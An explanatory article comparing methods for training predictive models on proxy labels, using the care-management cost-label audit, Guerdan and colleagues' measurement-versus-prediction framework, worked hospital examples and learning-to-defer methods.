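# Methods for learning from proxy labels, compared by measurement model, prediction model and assumptions

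## What is a proxy label, and how can it differ from the outcome that matters?

A proxy label is a recorded outcome used in place of another outcome to train a predictive model. The model learns from past cases to predict the label from facts that were known before the outcome. Hospitals use such models to pick patients for extra care, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers use them to rank applicants. Often the database doesn't record what these users want to know, such as how sick a patient is or whether a person will commit another crime. Developers then train the model on something closely related that is recorded, such as a bill, an arrest or a manager's review.

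Random noise in a proxy label is usually a smaller problem than a systematic difference from the outcome, because more data can reduce the effect of the noise but makes a model reproduce the systematic difference more faithfully. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the outcome experts care about and the labels available for training, and traces it to five sources. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses "label bias" for training on proxies that systematically diverge from the outcome of interest, while *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats label bias and selection bias as separate threats to validity. Target variable bias is the wider term and more useful for comparing methods, since a method that removes one source can leave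 the others in place.

Data scientists usually train on a proxy because it is already available. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target. Textbooks describe measurement as starting with a concept, then designing an instrument for it, and only then collecting data. The interviewees mostly started from the data their organisation already held. They weighed validity against simplicity, the resources required, how well the target would carry over to other settings, and how well a model could predict it. The last criterion deserves some suspicion, because if a team replaces a target that models predict poorly with one they predict well, the final accuracy figure will look good whether or not the new target is the right one.

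### Notation

The discussion below uses five symbols. Its examples all involve a doctor deciding whether to enrol a patient in a programme of extra care.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | Target outcome: what the decision-maker cares about | The patient's medical need over the coming year |
| Y | Proxy label: the recorded outcome used for training | The cost of the patient's care over that year |
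| X | Covariates: recorded facts available to the model | Age, past diagnoses, prescriptions |
| Z | Unrecorded information: facts the doctor has and the model lacks | How breathless the patient looked in the consulting room |
| D | The past decision | Whether the doctor enrolled the patient |

The asterisk marks a quantity that nobody observes directly. When developers report a model's accuracy on cases held back from training, they mean its accuracy at predicting Y. Inferring how accurately it predicts Y* requires an assumption about how Y and Y* are related. Developers make such an assumption when they choose a label, usually without writing it down.

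Guerdan and colleagues arrange the five quantities in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. X and Z both have arrows into D, since the doctor uses the patient's record and appearance. D may have arrows into Y and Y*, since enrolment can raise costs and improve health. The link between facts about the patient and the outcomes can run either way. Smoking history contributes to disease, but an undiagnosed disease can also cause an odd test result.

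### The care-management audit

The standard example of a bad proxy comes from American healthcare. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointment slots. Places are expensive, so the systems buy algorithms that score patients to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's scores at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, its training objective and the patients' later health records. Outsiders can rarely see all of these for a commercial product.

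The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received the score with some background and considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its label was total medical expenditure. It predicted this from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input.

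Obermeyer and colleagues checked the score against both cost and health. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory values and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

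Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to receiving care, such as transport and work demands, and to how doctors and the health system treat Black patients, which leads to distrust. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately must understate the needs of Black patients, and improving its cost predictions would not help. A fairness check based on cost would not help either, since the score passed that check. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity.

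Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and compared the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile of each. That group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for modestly less of all spending than the group selected by the total-cost model (12.1% against 16.5%), but more of all active chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

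The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues write in their abstract that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation, not a retrained model, though it is easily mistaken for a result of relabelling. They swapped healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The result is a fair measure of how large the gap was, but it is much too high as a forecast of what a better label would achieve,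 at least judging by the 26.7% that the best of their own models reached.

The audit's measure of need, a count of chronic conditions, is also a recorded outcome. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses, so the count is probably biased in the same direction as the cost label, though less so. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a public synthetic version of the data in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. They also call the count an imperfect target, and they found that the cost label's error rates differed between enrolled and unenrolled patients. Need itself may not be the right target, since a programme with few places should presumably go to the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid the harder question of who would benefit most by assuming that the neediest patients do.

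An average can conceal the problem, as a later analysis of the synthetic data shows. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. When they grouped patients by how their features predict illness, the score was too low for the sickest third of patient-years and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. The disparity therefore came partly from where Black patients were concentrated and partly from the score treating similar patients differently.

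### Five sources of bias

The audit mainly concerns one kind of difference, that between a person's outcome and the proxy recorded for it. The other four kinds in Guerdan and colleagues' framework arise because someone acted on the case before the outcome was known.

In *outcome measurement error*, the target influences the proxy (Y* → Y), but the recorded value systematically differs from the true one. Re-arrest is a proxy for reoffending, but it also depends on where the police patrol. The error does the least damage when it is pure noise, the same for everyone. It can also occur at different rates in positive and negative cases, so that the label has more false negatives than false positives, or the reverse. It does the most damage when the rates vary with a person's features. Obermeyer and colleagues found this in medical bills, which were smaller for Black patients than for other patients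 with the same illness.

*Intervention effects.* The decision itself changes the outcome (D → Y, Y*). Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a case from the mid-1990s in which a neural network trained on records from Pittsburgh-area hospitals learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia received aggressive care that brought their mortality below that of the general population. A hospital that allocated beds by predicted risk would therefore have given them low priority. The label recorded deaths correctly, but the doctors needed to know what would happen to each patient if all received the same care. Tal adds that better data tend to make this kind of bias more pronounced, because the effect of care on the outcome is real.

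The usual notation is potential outcomes, where Y*₀ is what would happen to a person without the intervention and Y*₁ is what would happen with it. The data show at most one of these for each person. The one a decision-maker needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding who gets help, such as tutoring or extra care, needs the risk without that help (Y*₀), while a bank or bail judge needs the risk if the person gets the loan or is released (Y*₁).

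With *selective labels*, the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record at all (again D → Y, Y*). A court can observe re-arrest before trial only among defendants whom a judge released. A child welfare agency sees whether a child ends up in foster care only for the reports it chose to investigate. Detained defendants and children in uninvestigated reports have no outcome to record, unlike the pneumonia patients, who all had outcomes, though under varying treatment.

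*Selection bias* arises because the facts of the case influenced the past decision (X → D or Z → D), so the people with recorded outcomes differ from the people whom the model will score. If judges released few defendants from some group, the model has few examples from that group to learn from, and researchers have found that re-arrest models perform worse on groups that were often denied bail. If judges had instead released defendants by lottery, those released would resemble those detained, and selective labels would be a much smaller problem because the missing outcomes would only reduce the sample size.

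*Confounding* occurs when something unrecorded influences both the decision and the outcome (D ← Z → Y, Y*). Suppose doctors enrol the patients who look breathless, and breathless patients fare worse. Among patients with identical records, the enrolled ones do worse, so a naive comparison makes the programme look harmful. An analyst can correct for selection on X, because X is in the data, but standard methods of causal inference cannot fully remove the bias from selection on an unrecorded Z that also affects the outcome.

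### When the decision cannot affect the outcome

The last four sources all involve the arrow from D to the outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues therefore distinguish decision-dependent prediction tasks, where the decision that the model informs can change the target or its proxy, from decision-independent ones, where it can change neither. Bail, lending, hiring and medical treatment are decision-dependent, while estimating the nutrients in a meal, counting the jellybeans in a jar and judging whether a comment is toxic are decision-independent.

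If there is no arrow from the decision to the outcome, four of the five sources disappear. When people guess how many beans are in a jar, the count stays the same whatever they guess, so there is no second potential outcome and no intervention effect. Selective labels do not arise, because no guess causes the true count to go missing. Past guesses may have depended on X, but that does not affect which counts the data contain. A Z that influences both the guess and the count does not mislead, since nobody is trying to learn the effect of a guess. It can even help, because a person who sees something the model cannot may be able to correct it. Outcome measurement error remains, because it arises in the link between Y* and Y, which the decision does not affect. For example, the raters who label comments as toxic may still disagree with the people whom the comments hurt.

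Guerdan and colleagues' division rules out only the selection bias that past decisions cause. They acknowledge that selection bias in the broad sense can arise wherever people collect data non-randomly. For example, a toxicity model trained on comments from one website may do badly on another, even though no decision was involved. Also, "cannot affect the outcome" has to cover the record as well as the target. Ordering a biopsy does not cause cancer, but it does determine whether a diagnosis appears in the file, so the task is decision-dependent.

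Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments in which people made decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the design assumed that the proxy was the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Findings from these experiments may apply more readily to tasks like estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar than to bail decisions.

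### A thousand patients

A constructed example of outcome measurement error has 1,000 patients, 400 with a severe medical record and 600 with a mild one. The target Y* is a health crisis in the coming year. The risk is 60% for patients with a severe record and 10% for those with a mild one, so the expected number of crises is 240 in the first group and 60 in the second, 300 in all. The data record whether each patient's care was expensive but not whether the patient had a crisis, so high cost serves as the proxy Y.

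The proxy's false positive rate, α, is the chance that a patient who has no crisis has high costs. We set it at 0.1. Its false negative rate, β, is the chance that a patient who has a crisis does not have high costs, perhaps because they never reached a hospital. We set it at 0.3. Each rate is the same for severe and mild records. Nobody has intervened and every patient has a recorded cost, so measurement error is the only source of bias.

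Write η* for the true risk in a group and η for the share of the group that the proxy labels positive. A positive label comes either from a crisis that the proxy catches or from a non-crisis that it mistakes for one, which gives

η = (1 − β)η* + α(1 − η*).

Guerdan and colleagues use this formula in their paper on counterfactual prediction, with separate error rates for each possible decision. For the severe group it gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, and for the mild group 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16. In expected numbers of patients:

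| | Severe record | Mild record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Crises | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Crises with high cost | 168 | 42 | 210 |
| High cost without a crisis | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Labelled positive | 184 | 96 | 280 |
| True risk (η*) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Share labelled positive (η) | 46% | 16% | 28% |

The proxy misses 90 of the 300 crises and produces 70 false positives. These errors nearly cancel, leaving 280 positive labels, so a developer who checked only the total would be falsely reassured. Most of the missed crises are in the severe group, while most of the false positives are in the mild group, where they make up more than half of the positive labels.

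A model that learned these labels perfectly would predict 46% and 16%. It would still rank the severe group above the mild one, as it always will with fixed error rates if α + β is below 1. But the gap between the groups would shrink from 50 percentage points to 30, because it is multiplied by 1 − α − β = 0.6. This doesn't affect which patients the hospital selects if it only wants to fill 400 places with the 400 riskiest. If it instead enrols everyone with at least a 50% chance of a crisis, it would enrol all 400 patients with severe records using the true risks, but no patients using the model's predictions.

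The hospital cannot discover this from its own data, because different combinations of true risks and error rates produce the same label rates of 46% and 16%. The true risks could be 60% and 10%, with the error rates above. They could also be 46% and 16% with a perfect proxy, or 50% and zero with α at 0.16 and β at 0.24. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowledge from outside the data.

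## How does splitting measurement from prediction sort the methods?

Developers have to bring outside knowledge about the proxy into the model somewhere, and methods differ in where they do so. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues split the modelling into two functions to make this visible. A measurement model, F_m, constructs an estimate of the target for each past case:

Ŷ* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y]

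A prediction model, F_p, then learns to predict that estimate for new cases:

Ŷ = F_p[X] or Ŷ = F_p[X, D]

The hat in Ŷ* marks it as an estimate of Y*. Guerdan and colleagues call this estimate the "measurement hypothesis", and nobody can check it directly against Y*.

Few methods use all four inputs of F_m. The simplest measurement model copies the label, so a patient with high costs counts as in need. Y can also stand for several recorded outcomes, such as cost, readmission and emergency visits. The past decision D matters if enrolment changed the patient's costs, or if the doctor's choice is evidence of need. The covariates X matter when the rule for constructing the target differs between kinds of patient.

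Z_r (r for "runtime") is the part of the unrecorded information Z that developers have during training but the deployed model won't have. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of race or gender, which the law may bar from a deployed model. In the hospital, a research team might have noted how breathless past patients looked, while the enrolment software has no field for it. F_m can use those notes to construct the target, but F_p can't take them as input.

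F_p also can't use Y, since next year's costs don't exist yet. It uses D only if someone has already judged the new case by the time the model runs, for example if a doctor enters an opinion and the software combines it with its own estimate. This D is a new decision about the new patient, not one of the past decisions that F_m uses.

### Why held-out data can score only the prediction model

To score F_p, a developer trains it on some past cases and compares its predictions with the constructed target, Ŷ*, in the rest. This works because F_m has supplied a value of Ŷ* for every case. Scoring F_m the same way would require true values of Y*, and the hospital uses a proxy because it doesn't have them.

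Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients trains a model directly on the cost label, and the model predicts 46% for severe records and 16% for mild ones. Among new patients from the same population, these predictions will match the share with high costs, apart from chance. Developers often summarise such a test by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.68 against the cost label. The table gives the AUC against actual crises under four possible relationships between cost and crises, all of which produce the same cost labels.

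| How cost relates to crises | True risk, severe record | True risk, mild record | AUC against cost | AUC against crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is a perfect proxy | 46% | 16% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.3 | 60% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| α = 0.16, β = 0.24 | 50% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Error rates differ between severe and mild records | 20% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the last row, patients with severe records have large bills for routine care whether or not they have a crisis. Their false positive rate is 0.35 and their false negative rate is 0.1, compared with 0.025 and 0.3 for patients with mild records. The model then predicts crises no better than chance. More held-out patients would not help the hospital distinguish the four accounts, because they too would have cost labels and no record of crises.

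A higher score would not show that the labels measure the intended outcome either. Tal reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network trained on the pneumonia records, where the deaths were counted correctly but reflected the extra care that asthmatics received. A fairness metric computed from the same labels has the same limitation, as the care-management audit showed for cost labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a similar example from hiring, where the labels are performance reviews that are often skewed against certain groups.

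Developers nevertheless let the score of F_p influence their choice of F_m. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed were often flexible about validity but strict about predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project. The hospital's cost model would fall below that threshold, even though in two of the four rows it ranks patients by their risk of a crisis well enough to meet it. Another participant, who was modelling complications of diabetes, found a cardiovascular outcome hard to predict and switched to a kidney outcome. The features included kidney biomarkers closely related to the definition of the new outcome, which may have contributed to the model's accuracy. The participant accepted this because the project was a demonstration of a prediction method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use.

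In these cases, measurement does not come neatly before prediction. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams agree at the start on a minimum standard for each criterion, so that validity does not decline slightly with each revision. They don't recommend fixing the target before training anything, because they think that would rule out useful trial and error.

The claim that nobody can score F_m is also too broad. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* separates unobservable targets, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that are only hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs. A developer can collect the second kind for a sample of people. One of the interviewed data scientists used pupils' performance on an early software lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked the proxy against test scores from the few schools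 that supplied them. This check scores F_m, but only for people like those in the sample.

### The 2023 classification

Guerdan and colleagues used the two functions to sort thirteen works into nine rows. Ten of the works come from research on algorithmic decision support. The other three represent established methods from machine learning, the social sciences and biostatistics. In condensed form:

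| Method family | F_m: source of the target | F_p: prediction | Assumption | Bias addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–model teams (five works) | Y | F_p[X, D] | The proxy equals the target | None |
| Expert consistency | D where experts agree, Y elsewhere | F_p[X] | Experts who agree are right about the target | Measurement error, selection bias |
| Evaluation under selective labels | Y | F_p[X] | Decision-makers accept different shares of cases | Selection bias |
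| Counterfactual prediction | Y_d, the outcome under decision d | F_p[X] | Causal conditions such as ignorability and positivity | Intervention effects |
| Counterfactual prediction with training-only information | Y_d and Z_r | F_p[X] | The same conditions, given X and Z_r | Intervention effects, confounding |
| Group-dependent label noise | Y, with error rates that vary by group | F_p[X] | The conditions of "confident learning", which finds label errors from a model's confident predictions | Measurement error |
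| Label-noise learning | Y, with error rates that depend only on the true class | A model trained with an adjusted loss | Weak separability: some cases are practically certain positives and others certain negatives | Measurement error |
| Latent class analysis | Several proxies | A three-step procedure that adds covariates | The proxies are independent of one another given Y* | Measurement error |
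| Diagnostic testing without a gold standard | Several test results | None | Conditions that make the tests' error rates recoverable | Measurement error |

The first row covers systems that combine a person's judgment with a model's, for instance by passing some cases to the person. Its F_m column contains only Y, and the assumption is that Y* = Y, so in the hospital a costly patient counts as a needy one. Under F_p, the system predicts from the new patient's record and the doctor's decision. The last column reads "None" because the designers did not try to correct any of the five biases.

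The expert-consistency row describes a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Under F_m, the target for a past patient is the doctors' decision if doctors would consistently agree about such a patient, and the cost label otherwise. F_p uses only the new patient's record. The method assumes that doctors who agree are right about need. If they are, their decisions can address measurement error by replacing misleading costs, and selection bias by supplying labels for people without a recorded outcome.

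Both families use human decisions, but human–model teams use them for prediction, while expert-consistency methods use them for measurement. Suppose the doctors share a prejudice against some group of patients. A human–model team receives the prejudiced decision as an input and can learn to discount it to the extent that the cost labels reveal the mistake. A model trained on expert consistency learns the prejudice as part of its target. A hospital can see this difference in the two columns, but not from the word "human" in a method's description.

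### Reading the table with care

The last column is most informative for what it omits, because each method assumes away the sources it does not address. For counterfactual prediction, for example, the column lists only causal conditions, but the method also assumes an error-free proxy, because its F_m takes the recorded outcome under a decision as the target outcome under that decision. A hospital could use it to predict very accurately what patients would cost without the programme and still understate the needs of Black patients.

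Several entries need qualifying:

- Y_d is not a recorded input. The method has to infer it from X, D and Y for everyone who received a different decision. The cell names the quantity the method is after, not the data it uses.
- "Confounding" in the fifth row covers only confounders that someone recorded for training.
- Selective labels are one of the five sources of bias but never appear in the last column. The third row lists selection bias, although the paper behind it, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, has "the selective labels problem" in its title.
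- Label-noise learning does not have to produce a corrected label for each person. It can adjust the loss, the penalty that training minimises, which moves part of the measurement model into the training of F_p.

Guerdan and colleagues also write that developers cannot learn a measurement model from past data. This is true of the model's core assumption, but once developers have made that assumption, latent class analysis and the diagnostic-testing method estimate error rates from the data.

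Some of the methods in the table do different jobs and can be used together. Lakkaraju and colleagues address how to evaluate a model when past decisions have hidden some outcomes, while the diagnostic-testing method estimates the error rates of tests and trains no prediction model. A hospital could estimate its proxy's error rates with one method, train a model with another and evaluate it with a third.

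A bigger limitation is that the assumption column does not grade assumptions by strength. A court can check whether judges' acceptance rates differ by counting how many defendants each judge releases, but it has no comparable way to check that Y* = Y. Weak separability is a stronger assumption than it sounds. It fails among the 1,000 patients because neither group is certain to have a crisis or certain to avoid one. A hospital that relied on it would take the lowest label rate, 16%, as the false positive rate and the highest, 46%, as the share of crises that the proxy detects. It would then conclude that every patient with a severe record will have a crisis and that no patient with a mild record will, when the true risks are 60% and 10%.

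The table also has no row that addresses measurement error and intervention effects together, although the care programme involves both. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues addressed that combination in their paper on counterfactual prediction, also from 2023. The framework excludes, by design, clustering, generative models, and sequential settings such as reinforcement learning, where one decision changes the cases that come next.

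### Later work in the same scheme

Some recent methods, such as *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), would fit as new rows. This method separates a hidden factor that drives the true outcome from another that biases the recorded one. Its F_m uses the recorded outcome and additional proxies, and its main assumption is that the bias does not affect those proxies. In the hospital example, a laboratory value might qualify as such a proxy if access to care affected bills but not laboratory results. That is doubtful for patients who rarely get tested.

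*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) is close to latent class analysis. It starts from at least three imperfect labels per case, which may come from human annotators or different language models. It has a statistical analysis in place of F_p, such as an estimate of how the labelled trait relates to another variable. According to the paper, labelling errors can bias such an analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

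*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* fits less well because it keeps the label unchanged and changes the features, describing each case through an interpretable rubric. This can reduce label bias by withholding from F_p the features through which it would learn the bias. But the method's F_m is just Y, as for the human–model teams, so a reader of the table would expect "None" in the last column. The scheme therefore needs a place for corrections that work through X.

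Other authors divide measurement itself into parts. Tal distinguishes poor labels from "target specification bias", the problem with the pneumonia deaths. F_m combines the two, although better record-keeping can fix only poor labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examines an earlier stage, how Y is produced. It treats each human annotation as depending on both the property being labeled and the annotator's cognitive, contextual and social circumstances.

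*Position* (2025), which applies social-science measurement to the evaluation of generative AI, covers systems that the 2023 framework excludes. It separates deciding what a concept means from building an instrument to measure it. If a measure of demeaning text fails to predict what should accompany such text, the problem may be the definition, the instrument or both. The same distinction would be useful for "medical need", because people can disagree about its definition before anyone discusses cost data.

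*proxymate* (2026), a framework and software package for validating proxies, organises the field differently, around four questions: whether the labelled sample represents the population, whether the proxy measures individual cases well, whether it supports the right decision in aggregate, and whether the results carry over to another domain. The 2023 table has no column for the last question. But *proxymate* relies on a sample with known primary outcomes, so it is less useful when nobody can observe the target.

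The table also has no row that targets the benefit of enrolment, which is the expected difference between Y*₁ and Y*₀, because both counterfactual rows target the outcome under a single decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* contrasts ranking people by this benefit with ranking them by risk. It accepts that helping the neediest first can be a legitimate goal, as long as the institution chooses it openly.

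Researchers may soon have many more measurement models to choose from. A 2026 methods lecture at the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) notes that, because measurement is expensive, researchers have often concentrated on justifying the measure they had instead of comparing several. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, point out that AI can make alternative measures cheaper to generate. Language models also write risk analyses, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether their code and explanations distinguish risk under past decisions from risk under a specified alternative. A hospital could now ask a language model for twenty definitions of medical need, construct a label from each and train a model on each label. Ranking the models by held-out accuracy would show which definition the hospital's records predict best, but the hospital would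 still have to decide which definition matches what it means by medical need.

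## What do methods assume when they leave the proxy label uncorrected?

The five works on human–model teams that Guerdan and colleagues classified all treat the proxy as equivalent to the target (Y* = Y). Other researchers also train on the uncorrected label but reject this assumption, and try to limit the damage by choosing which facts the model receives.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a model either predicts or passes the case to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train two functions of the record X. One gives a probability p_M that the label is positive. The other gives s, which is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. The person, who may also have unrecorded information Z, supplies a probability p_D. Training minimises

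L = −Σ [(1 − s) ℓ(Y, p_M) + s ℓ(Y, p_D)],

where the sum runs over past cases and ℓ(Y, p) = Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p). The loss therefore counts the model's error on the cases it keeps and the person's error on the cases it passes on.

Rejection learning, an older approach, uses a fixed penalty for handing a case to a person instead of accounting for that person's error, so the model hands over whatever it is unsure about. Madras and colleagues give the example of a rare, unpigmented melanoma that a model detects poorly and a doctor detects even less reliably. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, while learning to defer would leave them with the model.

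The classification gives the prediction model as F_p[X, D], which describes the whole system better than its trained part, since p_M and s depend only on X. Past human decisions affect training through the loss, and a new human decision becomes the output when s = 1. The system chooses between its own prediction and the doctor's decision before the doctor makes one, so it never compares the two.

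Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of insured patients. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second model, trained on the same labels but given one extra fact. For defendants, that fact was whether they later reoffended violently, which partly reveals the label. The simulated decision-maker got 24% of the labels wrong, against 29% for the baseline model. In another version, they flipped 30% of its predictions for younger defendants. The deferring model then sent it more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone.

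The experiment is a good test of whether a system can learn where a decision-maker is unreliable about Y. It can't show what happens when the decision-maker is right and the label is wrong, because the simulated decision-maker learned from the labels. The paper's work on fairness has the same limit, because Madras and colleagues penalise differences in error rates between groups but compute those rates from the recorded outcome.

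### Other ways to combine a person and a model

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, let the system pay a cost c to ask a person and then use the answer h in its prediction. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

q(X)[u(Y, m(X, h)) − c] + [1 − q(X)] u(Y, m(X)),

where q(X) is 1 if the system asks, m is its prediction and u is the value of that prediction given the label. Here the human judgment really is an input, although in one version of the method Wilder and colleagues got better results by simply outputting h whenever the system asked.

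Their data make the equivalence assumption easier to accept. In one task, a single volunteer classified a galaxy, and the label was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. In the other, pathologists under time pressure looked for breast cancer metastases on 127 slides, and the label came from a pathologist with unlimited time. Each label was a more careful version of the same judgment, and judging a galaxy or slide could not change it.

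Training the prediction model and the rule for asking a person together, rather than in sequence, reduced the combined penalty for errors and questions by 39% on average for the simplest galaxy models and by about 9% for larger ones. On the cancer slides, the reductions were mostly under 5%. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell among 10% of the slides, and joint training cut the model's error rate on those slides from 29% to zero. These results are useful for dividing work between people and models, but a hospital with only billing records to train on has no equivalent of the pathologist who worked without time pressure.

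*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) used human judgments as ordinary features in models trained to predict recorded reoffending within two years. Each of the 1,000 defendants had a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and an average of predictions from 20 online workers. For the 32% of defendants on whom the workers and COMPAS disagreed, the best model combining the two had an AUC of 0.60, barely above the 0.59 of a model that used the workers' score without COMPAS.

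For another 18.9% of defendants, both the workers and COMPAS were wrong according to the record. Tan and colleagues treat these cases as blind spots shared by people and the algorithm. Some may be errors in the record, since a person who reoffends without getting caught looks the same in the data as one who doesn't reoffend.

*Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) leaves the final decision to a person and trains a network to present the record as an image, such as a scatterplot or the facial expression of an avatar. The person uses the image to choose an action a, and training reduces the loss ℓ(Y, a). In one experiment, 12 computer science students had to tell two shapes apart in a plot of three-dimensional data. Their average accuracy rose from 68% to 91% over five rounds as the method found better viewing angles.

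F_p[X, D] fits this method only loosely, because the trained function produces an image instead of a prediction. Its first experiment used shapes with known labels, but its second, on approving loans, used repayment records, which exist only for loans that were granted. If a label were wrong, training would favour images that lead people towards the wrong answer, which could remove the disagreement with the label that might have exposed the error.

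### A doctor who is right and gets overruled

Suppose the hospital also serves 100 patients who live far away, 40 of whom will have a health crisis. Because these patients rarely reach the hospital, only 8 of those 40 will have high costs (β = 0.8), as will 6 of the other 60 (α = 0.1). One doctor knows the patients well and predicts every crisis correctly. Their records are so similar that the model gives each patient the same 14% chance of high cost, and so it predicts "no" for all of them.

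| | Crisis | No crisis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| High cost | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Doctor agrees with the cost label | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Model agrees with the cost label | 32 | 54 | 86 |
| Doctor is right about the crisis | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model is right about the crisis | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A system that learns to defer would overrule the doctor on all 100 patients. If the doctor gives a 90% chance of a crisis to each patient who will have one and 10% to the rest, the average deferral loss is 0.94 for the doctor and 0.40 for the model. The hospital's evaluation would show accuracy rising from 62% to 86%, even though the system would predict none of the crises.

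A system that takes the doctor's opinion as an input would do slightly better. Of the 40 patients whom the doctor expects to have a crisis, 20% have high costs, compared with 10% of the others, so the system would predict those rates. It would put the right patients first, but every patient would be well below a 50% threshold for enrolment.

The doctor can score higher than the model even when the label is imperfect. If the doctor is always right and the model always predicts "no", the doctor agrees with the label more often as long as the label catches more than half of the crises. Among the original 1,000 patients, where β is 0.3, such a doctor would agree with the cost label for 78% of patients with severe records, compared with 54% for the model. Some kinds of label noise always preserve rankings. The comparison goes wrong in groups where the label misses most of the true cases, and a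 hospital that has only the label can't identify those groups.

This is why Guerdan and colleagues enter "None" in the last column. The doctor's knowledge affects the system only as far as it helps predict cost. The expert-consistency method of De-Arteaga and colleagues would instead use doctors' decisions as the label when the doctors agree. They tested this method against a deferral model.

### An exception to "None"

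The entry is too harsh for one of the five works. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, start from data in which people chose an action and saw only the outcome of that action. Their system sends each new case either to a person or to an algorithm, and training maximises

Σ { d(X)(r − C) + [1 − d(X)] r π(D | X) / π₀(D | X) }.

Here d(X) is the probability of sending the case to a person, C is the cost of that person's time, and r is the recorded reward from the past action D. π is the probability that the algorithm would choose D, and π₀ is the estimated probability that people chose it. Suppose doctors enrolled one in five patients with a certain record, and the algorithm would enrol them all. Each enrolled patient then counts five times, once for themselves and four times for similar patients whose outcome under enrolment nobody saw.

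If its assumptions hold, this weighting by Gao and colleagues reduces selection bias that depends on recorded facts, as well as intervention effects, where outcomes are missing because someone took a different action. The reward r is still the recorded one, so if r measures savings on bills, the system will learn to save on bills.

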